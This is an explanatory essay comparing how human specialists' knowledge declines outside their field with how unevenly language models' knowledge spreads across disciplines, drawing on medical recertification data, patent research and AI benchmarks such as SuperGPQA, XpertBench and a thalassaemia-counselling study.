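Performing worse outside a specialty matters less if specialists can tell when it happens. Wineburg's second historian could, though he knew from the start that the topic was outside his specialty. He admitted confusion three times as often as the Lincoln specialist, and his questions led him to the evidence he needed.

People who think they know a subject well can also claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about a subject and then how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them invented. People who rated their financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim familiarity with invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

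Two further results make it unlikely that people overclaim simply to impress others. Warning participants that some terms were fictitious did not remove the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. Bownds (2015), in *Overclaiming*, a blog post about the research, also describes an experiment in which participants took either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. Those who took the easy quiz then thought they knew more about geography, and were more likely to claim they had heard of places that do not exist. The quiz taught them little, so their higher opinion of their own knowledge seems to be a cause of the overclaiming.

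The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concluded that experts can find it hard to recognise when they are out of their depth. The experiments support a narrower claim, because Atir and colleagues classified people by how expert they felt, and someone can feel expert in personal finance without any training in it. A scientist who has spent years being corrected by reviewers may be more careful. In the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, Atir limits the point to people who "believe they have a relatively high level of knowledge".

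Atir and colleagues found that people overclaimed knowledge specifically in the subjects they thought they knew. People who felt knowledgeable about biology, for example, tended to say they knew invented biological terms. If the same holds for scientists, a virologist would readily admit to knowing nothing about contract law, but would be most likely to overestimate their knowledge of other parts of virology. Self-ratings would then be least reliable for neighbouring fields, where they matter most to a study of how knowledge falls off outside a specialty.

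The effect on such a study is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of answers that participants wrongly label as inside their subarea, among all those they label as inside. Let b be the share they wrongly label as outside, among all those they label as outside. If people are equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions of each kind, then

measured fall-off = true fall-off × (1 − a − b)

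In the invented field, specialists score 70% inside their subarea and 30% outside it. If 40% of the "inside" labels and 10% of the "outside" labels are wrong, the measured scores are 54% and 34%, so the measured fall-off is 20 points instead of the true 40. Similar labelling errors could have shrunk the gap in BrainBench's comparison by self-rated expertise. In a matched baseline like SecureBio's, people who overclaim expertise would instead lower the specialists' score.

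Schunn and Anderson relied less on participants' own judgment of their expertise, because they could check each participant's specialty against that person's publications on memory. Benchmark organisers could do the same, although a publication list leaves out techniques that someone uses every week but never writes about. They could also borrow the invented terms, by adding two or three methods that do not exist to the form on which virologists tick their areas of competence. Anyone who ticked one would need a closer check before answering questions about the real methods.

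## Medical and career records of specialists who leave their field

The experiments on physicians and psychologists had very few participants. Medical examinations can provide larger samples, because clinicians in the United States must retake a test of general medicine some years after they qualify, whatever they have specialised in since.

### Physician assistants six years after qualifying

*Medical knowledge decline* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 3,139 physician assistants who first certified in 2013 and took a recertification test in 2019 and 2020. Physician assistants examine and treat patients but train for less time than doctors. Of those in the study, 52% worked in a single specialty and the rest worked in general fields such as family or emergency medicine.

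Both tests cover 14 areas of medicine, most of them organ systems. For each specialty, Liu and colleagues gave every area one of three labels: "dominant" for the area its practitioners use most, "relevant" for up to two others they often use, and "distant" for the rest. In neurosurgery, for example, the nervous system is dominant, the heart and the hormonal system are relevant, and psychiatry is distant. Experienced physician assistants who did not know the purpose of the study checked the labels.

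Liu and colleagues counted someone as proficient in an area if they scored in the top 60% of all test-takers there. They recorded who gained or lost that status between the two tests. The last two columns of the table are sums of their published shares.

| Area | Lost proficiency | Gained proficiency | Proficient at first test | Proficient at recertification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 14% | 28% | 61% | 75% |
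| Relevant | 21% | 24% | 58% | 61% |
| Distant | 23% | 23% | 56% | 56% |
| Any area, for generalists | 19% | 25% | 56% | 62% |

At the first test, future specialists were only 5 points more likely to be proficient in what became their dominant area than in a distant one. At recertification the difference was 19 points, so most of the gap opened after they had qualified. These results are good evidence for the fall-off claim because they compare areas within the same group of people, and ranking everyone within each area largely removes differences in difficulty between areas.

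The 19-point gap is in the share of people who are proficient, not in accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the gap corresponds to about half a standard deviation, and the average specialist would outscore about 70% of the people for whom the area is distant. That is a clear advantage, but the two groups overlap a lot.

The odds of losing proficiency were about 2.3 times as high in relevant and distant areas as in dominant ones, with no significant difference between relevant and distant areas. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur just outside the specialty. This may be because a specialist uses only a small part of a neighbouring area. For example, a physician assistant in neurosurgery may check a patient's heart before an operation but never manage heart disease.

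Liu and colleagues describe their results as a decline in knowledge, but their cut-off makes this hard to establish. They counted the top 60% at each test as proficient, so the proficient share would have stayed the same even if everyone had forgotten half their dermatology. The results show that specialists' standing relative to their colleagues improved in their own area and stayed about the same in distant ones. People near the cut-off can also cross it by chance, since each person answers only a limited number of questions per area.

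### Doctors' scores on general examinations

Liu and colleagues also cite research by Peabody and others in which physicians who were recertifying had a higher average score but a lower pass rate than those certifying for the first time. This can happen when scores are more spread out, with more people far above the pass mark and more below it. Peabody attributes the pattern to experienced physicians knowing more, but over a narrower range.

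Comparisons between types of doctor give conflicting results. In *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation*, specialists in internal medicine outscored general practitioners on a test of medical knowledge. In older American research, well-trained generalists did better than cardiologists and gastroenterologists. The German specialists were mostly younger than the general practitioners, and specialist training differs between the two countries, so neither result shows much about specialisation itself.

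Doctors also differed before they specialised. In *The knowledge base of certified internists* (1989), 183 practising internists took a written examination. Their scores on the certification examination 7.6 years earlier accounted for 70.9% of the variation that the researchers could explain. If abler doctors prefer some specialties, a comparison between specialties will partly measure that preference. The physician assistants' results are more useful because they include a score from before the assistants specialised.

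Some of what specialists don't know outside their specialty may be things they never learned. *The effect of changes in medical knowledge on examination performance* (Day, Norcini and colleagues, 1988) analysed a 1980 recertification examination in internal medicine. Doctors who had been out of training longer did worse on new or changing knowledge, but about as well on knowledge that had stayed the same. A cardiologist might likewise remember what medical school taught about the thyroid but never have learned about later treatments.

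Some doctors object to being tested so broadly. *Recognized focused practice*, an article about neurosurgeons, argues that a general examination does not suit a surgeon who now operates only on the spine or the base of the skull. American boards of family and internal medicine have piloted separate recognition for doctors who work only in hospitals. A narrower examination may be a fairer test of the care a surgeon gives, but it would no longer measure how much the surgeon knows about the rest of neurosurgery.

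### Subspecialists who read a scan again

When a patient moves to a cancer centre, a radiologist there who specialises in one part of the body often rereads scans that another radiologist has reported on. Hospitals can then count how often the two disagree, and later evidence sometimes shows who was right.

*Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* summarises several such studies. Zan and colleagues looked at 7,465 neuroradiology scans (of the brain and nervous system) and found clinically important differences between the first and second readings in 7.7%. Judged against the definitive diagnosis, the second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases. Dudley and colleagues compared reports for 396 patients referred to cancer surgeons. The reports disagreed in 41% of cases, and the second reading was correct in 94% of the disagreements.

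A simple calculation turns these figures into a difference in accuracy. If exactly one reading is right in every disagreement, then

second reader's advantage = share of cases in dispute × (share the second reader got right − share the first reader got right)

For Zan and colleagues, this is 7.7 × (0.84 − 0.16), or about 5 points. For Dudley and colleagues, it is 41 × (0.94 − 0.06), or about 36 points. The formula also assumes that the cases with a known answer are typical of all disputed cases.

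The advantage varies so much partly because researchers count different things. Zan and colleagues counted only clinically important differences, which are rarer than differences of any kind. The type of case also matters. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that rereading scans of head and neck cancer changed its stage in 56% of cases and the treatment plan in 38% of patients. Among patients who had surgery, tissue examination confirmed the second opinion 93% of the time. Earlier radiology studies that the paper cites found disagreement about diagnosis or stage in 11% to 49% of cases. For expert second opinions in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples, the range was 7% to 66%.

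Only some disagreements affect the patient. In a study of breast imaging by Whorms and colleagues, cited in *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection*, specialists disagreed with the original report in 16% of cases. The disagreements changed treatment in 7% of all cases and revealed further cancers in 4%.

Specialist knowledge probably explains only part of this advantage. Any second look can catch a mistake, even if the second reader has the same training as the first. The second reader may also know more about the patient by then, including what the first radiologist wrote. *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* acknowledges that it included only scans with a formal request for a second opinion, and that deciding what counts as a disagreement is partly subjective. Giving some of the scans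 to a second general radiologist would show how much of the benefit comes from the specialty.

A much larger comparison, a 2001 study of 485,661 chest X-rays by Cascade and colleagues, found a smaller effect. According to the review *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, chest specialists and other radiologists made incorrect diagnoses at the same overall rate, although the others made more seemingly obvious mistakes. The review adds that several possible biases complicate these conclusions. Still, many radiologists read chest X-rays routinely, while judging how far a throat cancer has spread is not routine for them. This difference fits the suggestion from the experiments on heart and lung specialists that how much doctors lose outside their specialty depends on how often they still see the other field's cases.

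### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI (2025), tests how well a generalist diagnoses cases from all over medicine, whereas the second-reading studies compare specialists with whoever read the scan first. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A physician or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and gives only the findings requested. If the original case did not include a test, this model makes up a plausible result.

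The physicians were 21 generalists from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone and could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources. Nori and colleagues banned web search because the original cases are online. They set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible. Each physician completed 36 cases on average and spent 11.8 minutes per case.

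Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as listing the most likely diseases or looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The costs in the table are estimates based on American prices.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
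| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Even the best physician, who got 41% right, scored lower than GPT-4o. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This difference probably did not favour the models, because they tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' lead.

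A diagnosis counted as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Since o3 also graded the answers, the grades could have been biased towards its own. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 diagnoses from their most accurate system and 56 from the human participants. The physicians disagreed with o3's grades only five times, and in four of those cases they thought the grade was too strict.

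Nori and colleagues attribute the result to the size of medicine. They argue that no single doctor could be expected to master all of these cases, because nobody can master the whole field and doctors have to choose early between broad and deep knowledge. They think the best language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

But this also makes the comparison unusual, because in practice a primary care physician who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the specialised tests and makes the diagnosis. Physicians also ask colleagues and consult textbooks. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether the proper comparison is a whole hospital team, which is the argument for panels applied to medicine. They also note that in remote places with few resources, a patient may have only a lone generalist.

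The study therefore shows that generalists working from memory do badly on rare and difficult cases from many specialties. Because no specialists took part, it does not show how well an oncologist would do on the cancer cases or how much worse they would do on the others. Suppose a hospital referred 90% of the cases to the right specialist, and a specialist who received the wrong kind of case did no better than the generalists' 20%. The right specialists would have to diagnose about 87% of their cases correctly for the hospital to reach 80% overall. Nori and colleagues could test whether they can by giving each case to doctors from the relevant specialty. Offline textbooks would let the doctors look things up without finding the published answer.

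The physicians made 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 per case, so researchers could also check whether different physicians solved different cases. If they did, even these generalists would know more as a group than their 19.9% average suggests.

### The burden of knowledge

Researchers face the same pressure to choose between breadth and depth, and there is some evidence that it has grown. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that every advance adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can contribute. Inventors can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower slice of their field, but narrower inventors need collaborators. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

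Jones tested the argument on American patents, using about 2.1 million from 1975 to 1999 for most of his measurements. He found three changes over time:

- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, among inventors aged 25 to 35 whose first patent came after 1985.
- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The probability that an inventor working alone would switch to a different technical field between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

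The age figure depends on birth dates that Jones found for about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these inventors were not a random sample. He measured field-switching only for people working alone. This is because a patent's category describes the invention, so a chemist could appear to have switched fields just by joining a team of engineers.

Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field, regardless of how much knowledge lay behind its patents.

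His model explains why age doesn't differ between fields. The cost of an inventor's education is

E = (b × D)^ε

where D is the depth of knowledge in the field, b is the breadth of the slice that the inventor learns, and ε is a positive number that determines how quickly the cost rises. People move towards fields where they expect to earn more, which evens out incomes, so inventors in different fields end up willing to invest the same amount in education. If E is the same everywhere, b × D must be too. An inventor in a field with twice the depth therefore learns half the breadth.

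This is a reason to expect specialists to know little about neighbouring fields, and less with each generation. But Jones did not test what any inventor knew. Someone who stays in one field may be able to work in another but have an employer who pays for only one kind of work.

### The pivot penalty

A later line of research looks at scientists who do move. In *The pivot penalty in research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their creators' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same researcher's earlier papers cited:

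pivot = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are lists of how often each journal appears in the earlier and new references. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how alike the two lists are. The pivot ranges from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no journals in common. For example, if a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

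The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers had. Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were about one and a half times as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited in their field and year, while those furthest from it were less than half as likely. This drop in impact has grown over the past five decades, as the burden-of-knowledge theory would predict.

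In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the framework and the data but was concerned that changes in what journals prefer to publish, or in when rewards arrive, could explain some of the pattern. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields, and thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention.

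### Why a career move is not a test of knowledge

A researcher who changes fields could be cited less even if they knew the new field as well as anyone in it. People who know their earlier work may not read the new paper, and people in the new field may not know their name. The researcher may also have no collaborators there to point out a mistake or mention the paper at a conference.

Researchers who move may also differ from those who stay. Some leave because their work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Others move because they have an unusually good idea for another field, which would make it look less harmful. Hill, Yin and colleagues partly addressed this by studying events that pushed or pulled researchers into new topics, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. Selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole penalty, but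 some of it may come from having to reach a new audience, as when a virologist writes about epidemics in schools for people who study schools.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they want to change discipline, even though they have little reputation to lose and have not yet built up the expertise and professional contacts that established scientists give up. The disadvantage is roughly three quarters smaller when one of their recommenders publishes in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive.

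A letter from a recommender in the new discipline may reflect knowledge as well as connections, because the student may have taken that person's courses or worked in their laboratory. The penalty therefore may not divide into three quarters from connections and one quarter from missing knowledge. Students who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. That could reflect gaps in their training, a poor fit with the department, or second thoughts about the move.

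Citations and admissions decisions are judgments by people who respond to names and connections as well as to the work. A more direct test would have specialists count the errors in anonymized papers, some by researchers who had changed fields and some by established members of the new field. The test would work best on papers with one author, because a paper with several would show what the team knew, but the growth of teams has made single-author papers harder to find.

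## How even language models' knowledge is across fields

People learn mostly from the work they do, so a specialist's knowledge of other fields fades or was never complete. A language model learns from text and has no specialty. This is the main reason to expect its knowledge to be broad, but it also suggests that its knowledge will be more limited on subjects people have written little about.

### How a model learns facts

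Developers train a language model by having it predict each word in a huge collection of text from the words before it. When the text is "Dante was born in Florence", the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that "Florence" becomes more likely to follow "Dante was born in". The collection includes chemistry papers, court judgments and poetry, so the model learns facts from many fields.

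A language model's recall of facts depends heavily on the text it was trained on. In an experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% on a test of simple facts after training on ordinary text, while the same kind of model scored 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

A language model usually needs more than one mention of a fact to learn it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, each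 tenfold increase in relevant documents added roughly ten percentage points.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and colleagues chose trivia questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents from a training collection, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on questions that had few, because the original model could rarely answer those either. So having more relevant documents very probably helps a model recall a fact, and isn't just a sign that the question is easy.

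The counts are rough, since only about 60% of a sample of "relevant" documents contained anything useful for the question. A thousand copies of one sentence also count the same as a thousand different explanations, though variety probably matters too. A model trained on a single wording may learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a differently framed question about the same fact.

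These results give a reason to expect models to be weaker in some fields than in others. If a typical fact about fish farming appeared in 100 documents and a typical fact about football in 10,000, the BLOOM figures would put accuracy about 20 points lower on fish farming. Most facts are closer to the fish farming example, because most of the knowledge in web-scale text appears infrequently, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

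Models from different developers are also likely to be weak in the same fields. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text, facts that were common in one were nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Larger models recall more rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate extrapolates far from one family of models, and the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text as they answered. Developers can also change the training text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model, describes treating fact-rich web pages as a separate part of that text.

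### Rare facts with and without web search

By late 2025, the best models still could not recall most of the facts in a test of specialised knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models without web access on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in law, health, engineering and other areas. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and the researchers used models' answers to make sure the test was hard enough. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%.

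Models were instructed to answer only if they were confident, so the test also measures whether they avoid answering when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, to 81% of the questions it did not get right. That is about 49% of the whole test, more than it answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 was right slightly less often (36%) but wrong on only about 31% of questions. Wineburg's second historian, by contrast, admitted when he was confused, although people can overclaim too.

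Web search largely fills the gaps in a model's knowledge when the question is simple and someone has published the answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that models score almost perfectly on its short factual questions once they can use tools. Test developers have responded by making the search harder. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes questions about rarely mentioned people and things, and questions that require finding several facts in sequence.

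Subjects that are rare in more than one way are especially difficult for language models without search. *KrishokChat* (2026) tests farming advice in Bengali, including which treatment to use on a diseased crop. The best model tested, from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, recommended a correct treatment in 43.64% of cases, and two small models did so in about 13%. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, which could score considerably higher.

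However, models that can search still need knowledge. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* notes that knowing a subject helps a model write useful search queries, and that complex requests often require combining several facts. The novices who searched the web for answers to virology questions had a similar difficulty. Search also can't find knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Scores in 13 disciplines

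A single average hides how a model's accuracy varies between fields, so *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 26,529 questions from 285 graduate-level subfields, including neglected ones in agriculture and light industry. It groups the subfields into 72 fields and 13 disciplines. Most questions have about ten options, so guessing gets about 10% right.

The table gives the scores of three models from the original comparison. The range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation measures how far its scores typically are from its own average:

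standard deviation = √( (1/k) × Σ (score in field i − average score)² )

where k is the number of fields. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Discipline | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 50.9% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| Economics | 61.2% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Education | 53.3% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Engineering | 59.2% | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| History | 61.0% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
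| Law | 63.9% | 60.2% | 45.7% |
| Literature and arts | 55.8% | 50.4% | 39.4% |
| Management | 57.3% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Medicine | 62.3% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Military science | 60.5% | 59.5% | 46.3% |
| Philosophy | 61.4% | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| Science | 61.8% | 45.0% | 61.7% |
| Sociology | 64.3% | 64.3% | 46.2% |
| Range | 13.4 points | 19.3 points | 24.9 points |
| Standard deviation | 3.9 points | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |

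OpenAI's o1 scored fairly evenly across disciplines. Some of the spread in its scores is noise, because a few disciplines have few questions; sociology, where it scored highest, has only 143. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

The spread in scores also arises partly because some disciplines' questions are harder than others. The ten best models in each discipline averaged about 47% in agriculture but 58% in economics. Subtracting these averages from o1's scores reduces their standard deviation from 3.9 to 2.8 points. Agriculture is then no longer o1's weakest discipline, since o1 beat the average by 4 points in agriculture and by only 1 in education.

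o3-mini is a clear example of a model that is strong in one discipline and weak in another. It scored almost the same as o1 in science but 24 points lower in history. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the contrast. The likely reason is that o3-mini is a smaller model that OpenAI trained heavily to reason. About 66% of the science questions require calculation, compared with 1% of the history questions, which mostly depend on remembered facts. Du and colleagues also suspect that some science and engineering questions may have leaked into the newer models' training data.

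Many of the questions came from Chinese textbooks, which Du and colleagues think may partly explain why models from Chinese companies did well. They also used models' answers to identify and remove easy questions, which tends to make scores in different fields more similar.

An average for a broad discipline can hide a weak subfield, but scores for single subfields are less certain. A subfield may have as few as 50 questions, and a score of 60% on that many could easily be 7 points higher or lower by chance.

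### Whether newer models are more even

Newer models can look more even across fields simply because their scores are higher. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports scores by research area on four-option questions. GPT-4o scored between 43% in chemistry and 63% in neuroscience, while the much newer GPT-5.4 scored between 77% in medicine and 90% in environmental science. The standard deviation across the eight named areas was 6.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 for GPT-5.4.

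But scores near 100% have less room to differ. GPT-4o made about 1.5 times as many errors in its worst area as in its best, and GPT-5.4 made about 2.2 times as many. GPT-5.4's knowledge is therefore more even when measured by the percentage of correct answers, but less even when measured by error rates. Error rates matter more to someone deciding how carefully to check a model's answers.

The scoring rule can change the spread even more. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports average scores for three leading models in 16 disciplines. Under the standard rule, the averages ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. Under a stricter rule that rewards only complete answers, they ranged from 25.8% to 82.5%. All-or-nothing scoring widened the differences on the virology questions in much the same way.

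### Whether each model has its own strong fields

*XpertBench* (2026), a test of professional work from the Chinese company ByteDance, emphasises differences between models. Lawyers, doctors, financial analysts and other specialists wrote its 1,346 tasks and the checklists for marking them. One finance task is to compare two American defence companies' orders, profits and cash flow. The published results cover 245 of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers using the checklists and an example of human marking. The table shows four leading models, with the range and standard deviation calculated from their scores.

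| Domain | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Doubao 2.0 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 62.4% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 37.3% |
| Range | 33.4 points | 41.8 points | 35.2 points | 31.7 points |
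| Standard deviation | 11.6 points | 15.1 points | 12.6 points | 10.7 points |

*XpertBench* concludes that no single model is best for all expert work, and GPT-5.4's lead of about 11 points in finance supports this. But the other leads are small. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the next model by only half a point in law and about two points in the humanities, and with so few tasks, those differences could easily be chance.

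The models are much more alike than different. All four did worst in engineering and second worst in education, and three of them ranked the five domains in exactly the same order. To separate the shared pattern from each model's own strengths, one can write

score = model's average + domain's effect on all models + remainder

where the remainder is what is particular to one model in one domain. For these four models, the effects shared by all of them account for about 95% of the variance between domains (the square of the standard deviation). The remainders account for about 5%, and the largest is GPT-5.4's bonus of 7 points in finance.

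Other tests support the same conclusion. The three models in the business test ranked the 16 disciplines in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means identical rankings. In *AA-Omniscience*, models from three companies led in the six domains, but if several models are about equally good, small differences or luck will decide which comes first.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests some of the newest models on science prediction tasks, and a different model leads in each discipline. It also compares a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, with a group of Chinese models to see whether the gap between the groups depends on the discipline. The widest gap exceeded the narrowest by 0.154, but randomly shuffling the discipline labels of the 100 tasks produced a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. The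 data therefore give no good evidence that either group is relatively stronger in some disciplines, although 100 tasks may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which tests models' judgment of scientific papers, finds that most models do best in physics, but a few do not. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro did worst in physics, scoring 15.8 points compared with 58.6 in finance. The paper takes this as a sign that differences between disciplines partly reflect each model's training data. However, a very low score in one field does not necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge there. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 6.3 points in physics, which the paper attributes to an unstable run of the model's tools.

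There are two possible explanations for why the models all score lower in engineering than in law. The engineering questions may be harder, in which case human engineers would also score lower on them than human lawyers would on the law questions. Or text about engineering practice may be scarce in every developer's training data, which would lower all the models' scores. Comparing models with one another cannot distinguish these explanations, but testing human specialists in each field on the same questions would help.

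### Thalassaemia counselling

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, tested four models in a narrow medical subspecialty, thalassaemia counselling, with two senior counsellors as a baseline. Thalassaemia is an inherited blood disorder in which the body makes too little of the α or β protein chain in haemoglobin. Genetic counsellors use a couple's blood and gene tests to work out whether their children could be affected and how severely. The study gave the models and the counsellors 150 real cases from a hospital in southern China.

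The researchers first tested the four models on 1,080 questions from a training textbook. All of them scored above 90% on single-choice and true-or-false questions. On questions with several correct answers, they scored between 72% and 87%.

For each couple, the models then had to interpret the test reports, estimate the genetic risk, predict the child's condition and recommend what to do. Six experts, each with over 20 years' experience, rated the answers from 1 to 5. They counted a score of 2 or less as a severe error if all six agreed. The table gives the average accuracy ratings and the number of severe errors by all four models together.

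| Task | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting test reports | 4.92 | 4.84 | 4.68 | 4.71 | 3 |
| Estimating genetic risk | 4.83 | 4.59 | 4.34 | 4.35 | 40 |
| Predicting the child's condition | 4.62 | 4.17 | 3.95 | 3.79 | 76 |
| Recommending what to do | 4.60 | 3.91 | 4.01 | 3.72 | 26 |

ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek interpreted test reports about as well as the senior counsellors, while Gemini did significantly worse. All four models scored below the counsellors on the other three tasks. The counsellors made no severe errors, while the models made 145, including 6 by ChatGPT and 61 by DeepSeek.

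Performance differed sharply even within a single subspecialty. All 145 severe errors were in cases that involved α-thalassaemia, alone or combined with β-thalassaemia. The 40 couples with only β-thalassaemia had none, though they would have had about 39 if the errors had been spread evenly across couples.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the reasoning, not to missing knowledge. β-thalassaemia usually follows the textbook inheritance pattern, in which two carriers have a one-in-four chance of a severely affected child. The α chain is more complicated because people normally have four copies of its gene, two on each chromosome. If both parents lack two copies, the risk to their children depends on where the missing copies were. When each parent is missing both from the same chromosome, a child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting no working copy. When each parent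 is missing one from each chromosome, every child will have two working copies. Other variants can reduce a gene's output without deleting it, and a fault in the α genes can change how severe β-thalassaemia becomes.

This explanation is plausible, but the study does not rule out missing knowledge. The textbook scores are published by type of question, not by type of thalassaemia, so the models may have known less about the α form. Many combinations of α and β variants are also rare, and few documents may describe how a particular combination affects patients. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the models all the relevant facts in the prompt and checking whether the errors remain.

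The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The graders could recognise each model from its formatting, and the human results come from only two counsellors. The researchers excluded couples with unclear patterns of inheritance, so the counsellors' clean record applies to cases with a settled answer. Because the counsellors worked only within their own subspecialty, the study doesn't show how a geneticist who rarely sees thalassaemia would have done. Such a geneticist might also have handled the test reports but struggled with the predictions.

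### Models and specialists are uneven in different ways

A leading model's scores can be about as uneven as a specialist's, measured by standard deviation. In the invented field with ten subareas, each specialist scores 70% in one subarea and 30% in the other nine, which gives a standard deviation of 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on *XpertBench* have a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

But each specialist in the invented field is strong in a different subarea, while the models are strong and weak in mostly the same domains. A panel that sends every question to the right specialist raises the score from 34% to 70%. On *XpertBench*, GPT-5.4 has the highest average across the five domains, 66.4%, and choosing the best model for each domain would raise this only to 68.4%. These averages don't show whether models complement one another on individual questions within a domain.

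Uneven knowledge probably has different causes in people and models. People's knowledge depends on what they practise, and the physician assistants moved ahead of their colleagues mainly in the area they worked in. A model's accuracy depends more on how much people have written about a subject and on what the task requires. The models tested in ChemBench were weaker in analytical chemistry and chemical safety, though they had not specialised in anything else. A virologist who moves into immunology can improve through practice, but a model's developer has to find more text, change the training or give the model a search tool.

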